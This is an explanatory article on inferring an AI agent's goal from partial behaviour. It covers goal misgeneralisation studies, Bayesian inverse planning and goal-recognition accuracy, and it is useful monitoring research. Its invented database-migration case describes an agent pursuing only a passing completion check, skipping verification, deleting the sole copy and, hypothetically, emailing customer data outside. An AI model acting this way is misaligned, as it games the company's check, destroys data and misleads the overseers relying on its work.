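# Goal ambiguity in partial trajectories of autonomous AI agents

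## Why a stretch of behaviour can fit two goals

Goal ambiguity occurs when an agent's observed behaviour fits more than one account of what the agent is trying to achieve. The problem is familiar from the study of people and animals, and it now matters in practice for software because companies give long tasks to AI systems that run commands and edit files by themselves. A person who checks on such a system often finds the work half done. The steps recorded so far may be exactly the ones the person hoped for, and they may also be the ones a system with a different aim would have taken by then.

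### Agents, policies and trajectories

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly chooses an *action* based on its current situation, or *state*. For example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move across a small grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*, usually written π(a | s).

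A *reward function* describes a goal by assigning each state or action a number for how much it is worth to the agent. For the maze, it might assign one point to the goal square and zero to every other square. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward on average.

An agent following a policy from some starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in its run. A *partial trajectory*, or prefix, is the part of that sequence from the start to the present step. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat even a complete trajectory as a partial policy, which shows what the agent does in the states it visited but not what it would have done in others. A prefix also leaves the rest of the run unknown.

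An agent's actions so far can fit both the *intended goal* (what the person who set the task wants achieved) and a *rival goal*, a different one that the agent may be pursuing competently. "Fit" can have a fairly modest meaning here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. This definition allows several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour, and it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire it.

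An agent can also fail while aiming at the intended goal, because it lacks the skill to reach it or misreads the task. Shah and colleagues show how this differs from pursuing the wrong goal with an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but it capably followed a misleading partner from one wrong sphere to the next, losing points throughout.

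### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration of two goals behind one behaviour uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed as a test of how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

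Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On such levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" produce the same runs. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The training reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. This outcome is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

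Moving the coin did not settle everything, though. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the end wall, or it might simply be moving right, and the random coins cannot tell these apart. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going, which favours "move right". (Oddly, the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to the spot just before the wall. Even within one trained system, then, two components can point to different goals.)

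Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the standard agent picked up the relocated coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The coin often lies on the agent's way, and the small difference may come only from the agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava. Collecting the coin is therefore weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it, even in an environment where the two goals can diverge. There is clearer evidence that the agent was not pursuing the coin when the coin lies behind it and it stays pressed against the right-hand wall. The same paper reports 71.70% for a company's proprietary method that forms two hypotheses about the reward and asks a human to choose between them.

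Training can steer an agent away from a rival goal even when few training situations distinguish it from the intended one, but the share needed varies. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that such a small share is not always enough. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes kept producing mice that went to the corner until roughly one maze in ten had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in one maze in a hundred was enough.

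If mazes that distinguish the two goals make up a share α of training, and the score in each maze runs from 0 to 1, then a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most α from its average score. Training that accepts any score within α of the best may therefore keep that policy. One remedy is to let an adversary keep picking the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This worked in the corner maze even when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the goals. In a harder game of keys and chests, however, bad estimates of the best possible score made one version do worse than ordinary training.

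By the same arithmetic, an observer may learn little about an agent's goal from a long record of good results if the two goals would have led to different behaviour in hardly any of those runs.

An observer who knows an agent's training history has some evidence about which rival goal to expect before the agent acts, at least in toy mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to fetch an object of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a goal object for each. They then offered every agent a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs. A single score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often, correctly for about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and preferences learned in the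 first stage of training persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so there is no simple rule that agents favour shape or colour.

### An invented example: moving a database

The following case is invented, and simple enough to calculate with. A company asks an AI agent to migrate its customer database to a new server and retire the old one. The intended goal is a complete and correct copy. The company also has an automatic completion check, which counts the tables and rows on the new server and returns "pass" or "fail". The rival goal is that this check passes. The agent's run has seven steps:

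1. List the tables in the old database.
2. Obtain administrator credentials.
3. Reserve disk space on the new server.
4. Copy the tables.
5. Run the completion check.
6. Compare the contents of the two databases, or skip the comparison.
7. Delete the old database, of which no backup exists.

Counting rows does not check whether their contents are correct. A copy could garble every accented name or cut the last digits off every telephone number and still pass. But an agent that aims only to pass has good reason to do most of the same work as one that cares about the customers' records, since copying the tables is the obvious way to make the counts match. Both agents need the list, the credentials and the disk space, and they could leave identical logs up to the end of step 5. Their behaviour differs at step 6, because the comparison serves the intended goal but is no use to an agent that only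 wanted to pass and has already done so.

Any training process that rewards an agent according to some check creates the conditions for a rival goal that fits the same behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer's labels as the feedback. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "give the correct label" and "give the label that the engineer would give" earn the same reward on every example. They differ only later, on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favour one fully capable agent over another may produce the one that predicts the engineer's labels. The proof does not estimate how often this happens, but it holds even when the training labels are all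 correct.

### When the ambiguity ends, and when it does not

In the database example, an observer who is unsure after step 5 can resolve the doubt by waiting, as in many puzzles. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) study an agent that crosses a maze of locked doors to reach one of several coloured gems. Its early moves suit more than one gem, but when it picks up a key it does not need for the red one, the inferred probability of red drops sharply. How much a single action should change an observer's belief depends on how probable that action was under each goal. A skipped comparison is not proof of a different goal, because a careless agent with the intended goal might skip it too. Waiting is also risky when the next step is to delete the only other copy.

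Other pairs of goals cannot be distinguished however long one watches the agent. If the coin is always at the end of the level, watching a CoinRun agent finish a million levels will not show whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the end. Amin and Singh call this *experimental unidentifiability*, where the behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment but not in the current one. Friedl and colleagues define a closely related condition for training, *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that training includes. Distinguishing the goals requires changing the environment, for example by moving the coin.

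The database example would be in this position if the completion check compared every record in full and the agent could not tamper with it. The agent could then pass only by making a complete and correct copy, so no step of the run, including the last, would show which of the two goals it had. The company might reasonably not care as long as the check worked, but the difference would matter if a fault made the check accept any copy.

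An agent may change its environment as it acts, so it is not always obvious in advance whether watching it for longer will help identify its goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in which it had to gather apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present, so "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "prefer shields always" called for nearly the same play. In 200-step games, agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent trained on 25-step games then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour fell somewhere between the two goals. The longer games produced a situation that helped distinguish the goals without anyone altering the game.

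An observer may also not know an agent's internal model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which the observer knows what a medical AI is maximising and has seen the effects of both available treatments, but does not know the AI's internal model of why they work. Two different models fit everything observed. If patients also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 80% under one model, compared with 80% and 40% under the other. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though its goal is known.

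Finally, some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour at all. Amin and Singh show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as a price is the same price in dollars or cents. If one observer credits the database agent with 1 point for a correct copy and another with 100, they have nothing to argue about, provided that they scale everything else to match. (The added constant is harmless because their agents collect reward forever. Where an agent can end its own run, a bonus for every step is a reason to dawdle, and that does show.)

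*Representational unidentifiability* also covers an agent that values every state equally. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever it does is optimal for it, including a flawless migration followed by a careful comparison of every record. No experiment can rule this agent out. An observer can hope to recover a goal only if the agent has one, and then only up to the choice of units.

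## Scoring a trajectory under each candidate goal

It is often easier to predict what an agent with a known goal would do than to infer an unknown goal from an agent's actions. *Inverse planning* takes advantage of this. An observer estimates how likely the recorded actions would be if the agent were planning for each goal on a list, then converts these estimates into a probability for each goal.

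Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave the method its standard form in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), as a theory of how people understand one another. They had presented an earlier version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). They compare the method to vision, where a graphics program computes an image from a scene and a person looking at the image infers the scene. Planning likewise runs from a goal to actions, and an observer infers the goal from the actions. Different goals can produce the same actions, just as different scenes can produce the same image, so the observer also needs some idea of which goals are likely before seeing any actions.

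### From a list of goals to a probability

The calculation has six steps.

1. List the candidate goals.
2. Give each goal *g* a *prior*, P(g), which is the probability that the agent has this goal before anyone sees it act.
3. Plan for each goal. For each state *s* on the agent's route and each action *a* available there, compute Q_g(s, a), which measures how well the agent could still do at *g* if it took that action and planned perfectly afterwards. In a maze, this is usually minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that move.
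4. Convert these values into P(a | s, g), the probability that an agent with goal *g* takes action *a* in state *s*.
5. Multiply each goal's prior by the probabilities of all the actions observed so far.
6. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1.

For a run of *t* actions, the formula is:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the evidence. The sign ∏ stands for the multiplication in step 5, and ∝ ("is proportional to") stands for the division in step 6.

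*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) applies this to a simulated human and robot who fetch one of four coloured gems from behind locked doors. Each gem starts with a weight of one quarter, its probability of being the goal. After each move, the program multiplies each gem's weight by the probability of that move if that gem is the goal, then divides by the total of the weights. If the human begins by asking the robot for the blue key, the program also multiplies each weight by the language model GPT-3's estimate of the probability of those words under a plan for that gem. The same update works for any other evidence whose probability depends on the goal.

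Because step 3 involves planning, the same path can be evidence for different goals in different surroundings. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, an agent walks around the end of a wall with goals A and B on the other side. If the wall is solid, this is essentially the shortest route to either goal, and people who watched the animation thought A and B about equally likely. If the wall has a gap, an agent heading for B would have gone straight through, and the same people thought B much less likely. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect with a simulated drone that flies a roundabout path near an enclosure. A goal inside the enclosure becomes plausible only when something blocks the direct way in.

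The observer should count only actions that the agent chose. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes how a robot that infers a person's goal while helping them can get this wrong. If the robot has not moved yet and treats its own stillness as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. Similarly, if an engineer orders the database agent to run the completion check, running it is no evidence about the agent's goal.

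### Agents that make mistakes

For step 4, the observer has to decide how reliably the agent picks its best action. An observer who assumes that it always does must rule out a goal for good at the first detour. Baker and colleagues instead assume that an agent is more likely to take better actions, according to a rule known as *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here exp(x) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*, and dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how consistently the agent takes the best action. An agent with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large β almost never errs. For any two actions, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their values), so mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

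The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of Q. Doubling every reward makes a Boltzmann agent choose the highest-value actions more consistently, exactly as doubling β would, although it does not change how an optimal agent behaves.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a simpler rule. The action a hypothesis predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. The observer does not have to evaluate the other actions, but has to treat a harmless slip and a disastrous one as equally likely.

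### The probabilities for the database agent

In the database example, suppose the company assigns a prior of 99% to the intended goal (a complete and correct copy) and 1% to the rival goal (that the completion check passes). Steps 1 to 4 are equally likely under both goals. The remaining probabilities, like the example itself, are invented.

| Step | Probability under intended goal | Probability under rival goal | Likelihood ratio | Rival's probability afterwards |
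|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4. List, get credentials, reserve space, copy | same | same | 1 | 1.0% |
| 5. Run the check | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.1% |
| 6. Skip the comparison | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 | 7.9% |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the step under the rival goal divided by its probability under the intended one. Steps 1 to 4 multiply both products by the same number, so they cancel. This leaves 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0891 for the intended goal and 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.0076 for the rival. The rival's share of the total is 0.0076 / 0.0967, or 7.9%.

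The rival goal remains improbable, even though skipping the comparison is eight times as likely under it, because so few agents have that goal. In 10,000 such migrations, 9,900 agents would have the intended goal, and 891 of them would run the check and then skip the comparison. The other 100 would have the rival goal, and 76 of them would do the same. Most agents that skip the comparison are therefore careless agents with the intended goal. If the agent had made the comparison, the rival goal's probability would have fallen to about 0.2%.

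### How β changes what an odd action proves

The figures in the table assume a particular level of reliability. If β = 1, an agent with the intended goal values making the comparison about 2.2 units more than skipping it, because it makes the comparison nine times as often as it skips it and exp(2.2) is about 9. An agent with the rival goal values skipping it about 1.4 units more than making it. The next table keeps these values, along with those at step 5 (treated as a choice between running the check and not running it), and changes only β.

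| β | Probability of skipping under intended goal | Probability of skipping under rival goal | Rival's probability after the skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 44% |
| no mistakes at all | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The less often an agent makes mistakes, the more a skipped comparison reveals about its goal. The omission is no evidence if the agent acts at random, and it is conclusive if the agent never makes mistakes. The company therefore has more reason to worry when a usually careful agent skips the comparison.

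Baker and colleagues point out that a high β fits the shortest path to a goal very well but a noisy path very badly, while a low β fits almost any path moderately well and none closely. An observer who sets β low enough to allow for every odd action will learn the agent's goal slowly, if at all.

### Comparing whole plans

Some observers see only part of what an agent did, and computing Q for every action in every state can be expensive. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, score all the observations at once, and these may have gaps. For each goal G, an ordinary planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the right order, and then the cheapest plan that does not include them. Writing c for the cost of each plan, they set:

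P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the ratio determines both. The observer then multiplies P(O | G) by the prior and normalises as before.

One of their examples shows why they compare against the best plan that does not include the observed actions. An agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. Three goals lie above it, one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. A shortest route to each goal can start with that move, so their earlier method, which checked only whether the observations fit an optimal plan, could not distinguish between them. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could also have started sideways without lengthening its route, whereas for the goal straight ahead any other first move adds two steps. With β = 1 and equal priors, the comparison gives the goal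 straight ahead a probability of about 47%, and the others about 27% each.

The method also works when the agent wanders. In another example, an agent zigzags across a grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not optimal for any of them, so the earlier method would have ruled out all six. After six moves, the lowest-cost route to goal A has a cost of about 11.2 if it includes those moves and about 8.1 if it does not. For goal C, the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the moves have a probability of about 0.04 if the agent is heading for A and 0.30 if it is heading for C. C is therefore ahead at that point, although the agent eventually reaches E.

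For a single choice between two actions, such as step 6 of the migration, this formula gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann policy. The results can differ over longer runs because Ramírez and Geffner compare only the best plan that includes the observations with the best plan that doesn't, and ignore the number of plans of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observations, their formula gives the observations a probability of one half, when one in four would be more accurate.

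Each goal requires two runs of the planner, however many actions the observer has seen. One test involved stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, which meant solving 40 planning problems. With half of the actions visible, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took 24 minutes on average. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but it identified the right word less often. In another test, which was closer to the monitoring of software agents, the agent was a hacker and the candidate goals were combinations of gaining access, vandalism and theft on different servers. The method also assumes that the effects of actions are deterministic and that both the agent and the observer know the starting state completely.

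### A goal that is not on the list

The final division makes the probabilities add up to 1 even when every goal on the list is a poor explanation. Suppose the database agent, halfway through copying, emails the customer table to an outside address, and this has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the intended goal and 2 in 10,000 under the rival. The rival's probability then rises from 1% to 2%, which looks fairly reassuring to the company even though it should be looking for a third explanation.

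One remedy is to infer β along with the goal. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it closer to the table. The robot's list of things the person might care about does not include distance from the table, so the push looks almost random under every hypothesis. If the robot also estimates β, the estimate is low under every hypothesis, which is a sign that the list is inadequate.

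The robot still needs a threshold below which β counts as too low. For *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, 12 people each tried to correct one feature of the arm's movement. The researchers then estimated β from the recorded pushes, both with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model, and fitted a distribution to the estimates in each case.

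This warning can fail when it is needed. Bobu and colleagues note that a hypothesis on the list may explain the person's input fairly well even though the person wants something else, and the robot will then mistake the missing goal for slight noise. A richer list makes this more likely, because each input might fit some hypothesis, and it can take much more input to rule out every single hypothesis as an explanation for all of it. The same problem arises when an agent pursues a rival goal through mostly ordinary actions.

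Alternatively, the observer can consider more hypotheses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind or had an errand to finish first, such as posting a letter, but an observer who considers only fixed destinations has to call her erratic. They built one model in which an agent's goal can change after any step and another in which it can have a subgoal on the way. Both models explained the paths in all three of their experiments better than fixed goals did. However, the more often the observer expects the goal to change, the less they can infer about the present goal from the early part of the run. If the database agent could change its goal at any step, four steps of good work would give the observer little reassurance about its goal at the fifth.

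Open-ended goals are hard to list by hand. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian methods usually consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, and its own method infers short Python programs that can express subgoals and constraints. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a model that proposes goals based on which subgoals tend to occur together, then filters them by inverse planning. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses and estimates how likely each action is under them, while ordinary arithmetic produces the posterior. These methods can consider goals that nobody listed in advance, but each proposed goal requires more planning, and any goal they don't propose gets zero probability.

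### The wrong amount or kind of noise

An observer who does not know β can treat each combination of a goal and a value of β as a separate hypothesis, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. Suppose the company considers β = 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely, whichever goal the database agent has. After the skipped comparison, the rival goal's probability is 7.3%, far below the 44% for an agent known to have β = 2, because the omission is also evidence about β. If the agent has the intended goal, there is now a 65% chance that β is 0.5, the value for the least reliable agents.

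The amount of computation grows with the number of combinations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could check all of them in their experiments, but when there are too many to check, an observer has to rely on random samples, which makes the answer vary from one calculation to the next.

No value of β will help if the agent's mistakes are not random. Tan and colleagues describe an agent that must collect keys to reach a gem. It uses up its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. The agent acted sensibly on a plan that did not look far enough ahead. A Boltzmann policy models the move as a random error, and Ramírez and Geffner's method has no plan to score if the observed actions make the goal unreachable.

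Tan and colleagues address this by modelling the planning itself. Their hypothetical agent searches for a plan until it reaches a random limit on the number of states examined, carries out what it has found, and then plans again. A short-sighted failure can then count as evidence for the goal that the agent failed to reach. But there are too many possible partial plans to account for exactly, so the observer can only approximate the answer, by simulating a limited number of agents and discarding those whose behaviour does not match. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues have a similar problem with the route-finding program they use to model their drone. The program makes thousands of random choices to produce each path, so they cannot calculate a path's probability directly. Instead, they have to run the program repeatedly or train neural networks to help estimate it.

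### Priors that outweigh the evidence

The running of the check and the skipped comparison together have a likelihood ratio of about 8.4 in favour of the rival goal. What the company should conclude depends heavily on where it started:

| Prior for the rival goal | Probability after the skipped comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 89% |

Ying and colleagues give their goals equal priors, and Ramírez and Geffner do the same in their experiments. This is reasonable for four gems in a puzzle, but for an agent at work, giving equal priors to the assigned task and another goal means assuming that half of all such agents are pursuing the other goal. Giving the other goal a very low prior means assuming that almost none are, and a prior of zero is worst, since no evidence can raise it.

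The company could estimate the prior from earlier runs, but only if it knows what the agents in those runs were trying to do, and a rare goal may not appear in a small sample. Knowing how an agent was trained might help, although predicting goals from training has worked mainly in toy mazes. More observation reduces the influence of the prior, if there is time. Otherwise, the company can report the likelihood ratio separately and let each reader apply their own prior, but whoever decides whether to stop the agent still has to pick one.

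### When the agent believes something else

Suppose the database agent wrongly believes that the completion check already compares the contents of every record. Even with the intended goal, it would have little reason to compare them again, and might skip step 6 with a probability of 0.80, the same as under the rival goal. In that case, skipping the step would not be evidence for either goal. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent with the intended goal has this belief, the overall probability of skipping under the intended goal rises from 0.10 to 0.17, and the probability of the rival goal after the skip falls from 7.9% to 4.8%.

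The remedy is to infer beliefs and goals together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula in which the value of each action depends on the state the agent believes it is in, and the observer calculates a posterior for each combination of goal and beliefs. Baker and colleagues had left this out of their model, partly because finding optimal plans for an agent that is uncertain about the world is computationally intractable. Any practical version therefore needs approximations. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is for a given goal and belief. This avoids much of the planning but makes the result depend on the accuracy of the language model's estimates.

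The observer also has to score every combination of goal, β and beliefs. With 20 goals, five values of β and ten possible sets of beliefs, that makes 1,000 combinations. Many will fit the same run, because an agent with the right goal and a false belief can act just like one with the wrong goal and a true belief.

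## How accurately goals are read from partial trajectories

Researchers who build a simulated agent know its goal, so they can check how often an observer infers the right one. They usually show the observer the beginning of a run, ask for the most likely goal, then show more of the run and ask again. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of runs in which the observer ranks the true goal first. Random guessing is right 33% of the time with three candidate goals and about 4% of the time with 24, so an accuracy of 40% is slightly better than chance with three candidates and much better than chance with 24.

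### Twenty-four destinations

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 places to eat, study, exercise and so on. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five of the places are closed. The main model, a neural network, estimates these preferences and beliefs from the pedestrian's earlier walks, then combines the estimates with the current walk to predict the destination. Doering and colleagues compared it with a network that sees only the current walk, and with Bayesian inverse planning that uses a Boltzmann policy and a prior based on the pedestrian's past destinations.

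| Share of path seen | Main model | Current walk only | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.3% | 28.0% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 30.2% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 51.5% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 93.1% |

After a tenth of the path, the main model was right about the destination in only 13.9% of walks. Guessing the place the pedestrian had visited most often, without using the current walk, would have been right in 12.3%.

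Doering and colleagues treat the Bayesian model as an approximate upper limit because it assumes roughly the same near-shortest paths that their simulator produces, although the main model did slightly better from 40% to 60% of the path. The main model's decline at the very end is an artefact of its network averaging over every step of the walk, which dilutes the one step that shows where the pedestrian stopped.

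The network was much less accurate without its estimate of the pedestrian's preferences, especially early in the walk. Removing its estimate of the pedestrian's beliefs changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The pedestrians believed that few places were closed, so their beliefs only modestly affected where they went. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases in which a false belief matters more, such as a database agent that trusts the completion check too much.

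It is less clear that the main model's design explains its lead over other networks. One alternative learned from the same information about preferences and beliefs but could predict the destination without relying on its estimates of them. It reached 31.5% at half the path. In a separate comparison over five training runs, however, the alternative outperformed the main model, 25.3% to 19.6%.

### Detours and dead ends

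Tan and colleagues tested their planning-based observer on agents that make detours and sometimes get stuck. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of weighted hypotheses called *particles*, each consisting of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The main tests used ten particles per goal.

When the agent takes a step, each particle takes the next step of its own plan. The program then reduces the weight of particles whose predicted state does not match the agent's actual state. It extends a particle's plan only when the particle reaches the end of the plan or a state the plan did not allow for, so it never has to work out a complete route to every goal in advance.

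A goal's probability is its particles' share of the total weight. If a few particles have nearly all the weight, the program replaces the lightest ones with copies of the heaviest. An optional stage can bring back a discarded goal, or revise a plan from around the point where it departed from the agent's path. Tan and colleagues used this stage in their example runs but left it out when measuring the accuracy figures below, because it is slow and hard to tune.

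| Domain | Candidate goals | A quarter of the run | Half | Three quarters | Baseline with advance information, at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 53% | 56% | 67% | 86% |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking blocks to spell a word | 5 | 78% | 84% | 91% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65% | 87% | 87% | 100% |

The baseline in the last column computes a Boltzmann policy for each goal. It had a list of the states that the test runs would visit, which nobody watching a live run could have. Without the list, it did no better than chance in the server domain. An adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's method generally had the highest accuracy, and in the server domain it identified the goal correctly every time after a quarter of the run. But it needed up to 30 times more computation per step.

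Top-1 accuracy in the gem maze did not rise between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the run, but the average probability the observer assigned to the true gem rose from 37% to 61%. Top-1 accuracy depends only on which goal the observer ranks first, so it does not change when the observer becomes more confident in a goal it already ranked first.

These averages are little guide to runs that end in failure, because most of the domains do not allow an agent to get permanently stuck. The evidence on such runs comes from a few examples in the gem maze. In one, an agent picks up a key, opens a door, and then turns back for a second key it needs to reach the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search first favours the yellow gem and switches to blue when the agent turns back. The Boltzmann baseline keeps favouring yellow, because it assumes that agents make random errors, and such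 an agent might well undo its last few moves.

In the run described earlier in which the agent wastes its key, Sequential Inverse Plan Search identifies the agent's goal, the blue gem, two steps before the mistake and does not change its answer afterwards. The Boltzmann baseline ranks the red gem as most likely throughout, and the adapted Ramírez and Geffner method ends by giving all three gems equal probability.

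Tan and colleagues also asked a small pilot group to judge the agent's goal in ten runs, six of which included notable detours or failures. The group's answers correlated at 0.89 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann baseline. This shows that the algorithm's inferences from detours are much like people's, although people can be wrong about goals too.

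An observer's model of how an agent plans is never exactly right, so it matters how much a mismatch reduces accuracy. When five people played the games, the algorithm identified their goal three quarters of the way through a run in 79% of gem mazes and 73% of word puzzles. Its accuracy was only 43% on simulated agents that chose their word-puzzle moves by a crude rule of thumb. Giving the algorithm the agents' actual rule did not help (37%), so the difficulty came mostly from their near-random behaviour.

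### Agents with habits

An agent can consistently depart from an observer's idea of good planning, and an observer who knows the agent's habit can use it to infer its goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north. If that person sets off east, they are probably not going to the store, even if the eastern route is just as short.

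GRAIL learns one policy for each candidate goal by imitating recorded runs of agents known to have that goal. To score a new partial trajectory, it compares the actions each policy predicts with those the agent took, and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. This step involves no planning. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. The simplest is *behavioural cloning*, where the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each state.

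In a version of the park example on a small grid, the agent went north first when its goal was the upper right corner and east first when its goal was the lower right. The baseline had learned to reach each goal by trial and error, and its favoured routes to both began by going east. With 20–40% of the run visible, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1 score of 1.0, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the baseline. (F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1.)

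This is the largest gain in the study, and the choice of habit helps explain it. Anyone who knew the agent's habits could tell its goal from its first move. If the agent had gone east first for both goals, imitation could not have distinguished the goals until the routes separated.

The gains were smaller for agents that made needless turns before each move. With six candidate goals and 30% of the run visible, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and the baseline 0.57. With two goals and 10% visible, the baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.83 to behavioural cloning's 0.80. The baseline also did best when agents took the shortest path and there were only two or four goals. Each figure is an average over ten tasks, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.3, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

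Behavioural cloning needed only seven demonstrations per goal on the grid, but the database company would still struggle to use it. The company presumably has plenty of records of successful migrations, but it would also need runs by agents that it knew were trying only to pass the completion check.

### Language models as observers

A language model can attempt the same task without a planner or any demonstrations. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a planning puzzle, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The puzzles came from four domains, including block stacking and truck deliveries, and had about 14 candidate goals on average. They compared the models with a baseline that uses *landmarks*, the actions that any agent with a given goal must take. The baseline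 scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks seen so far.

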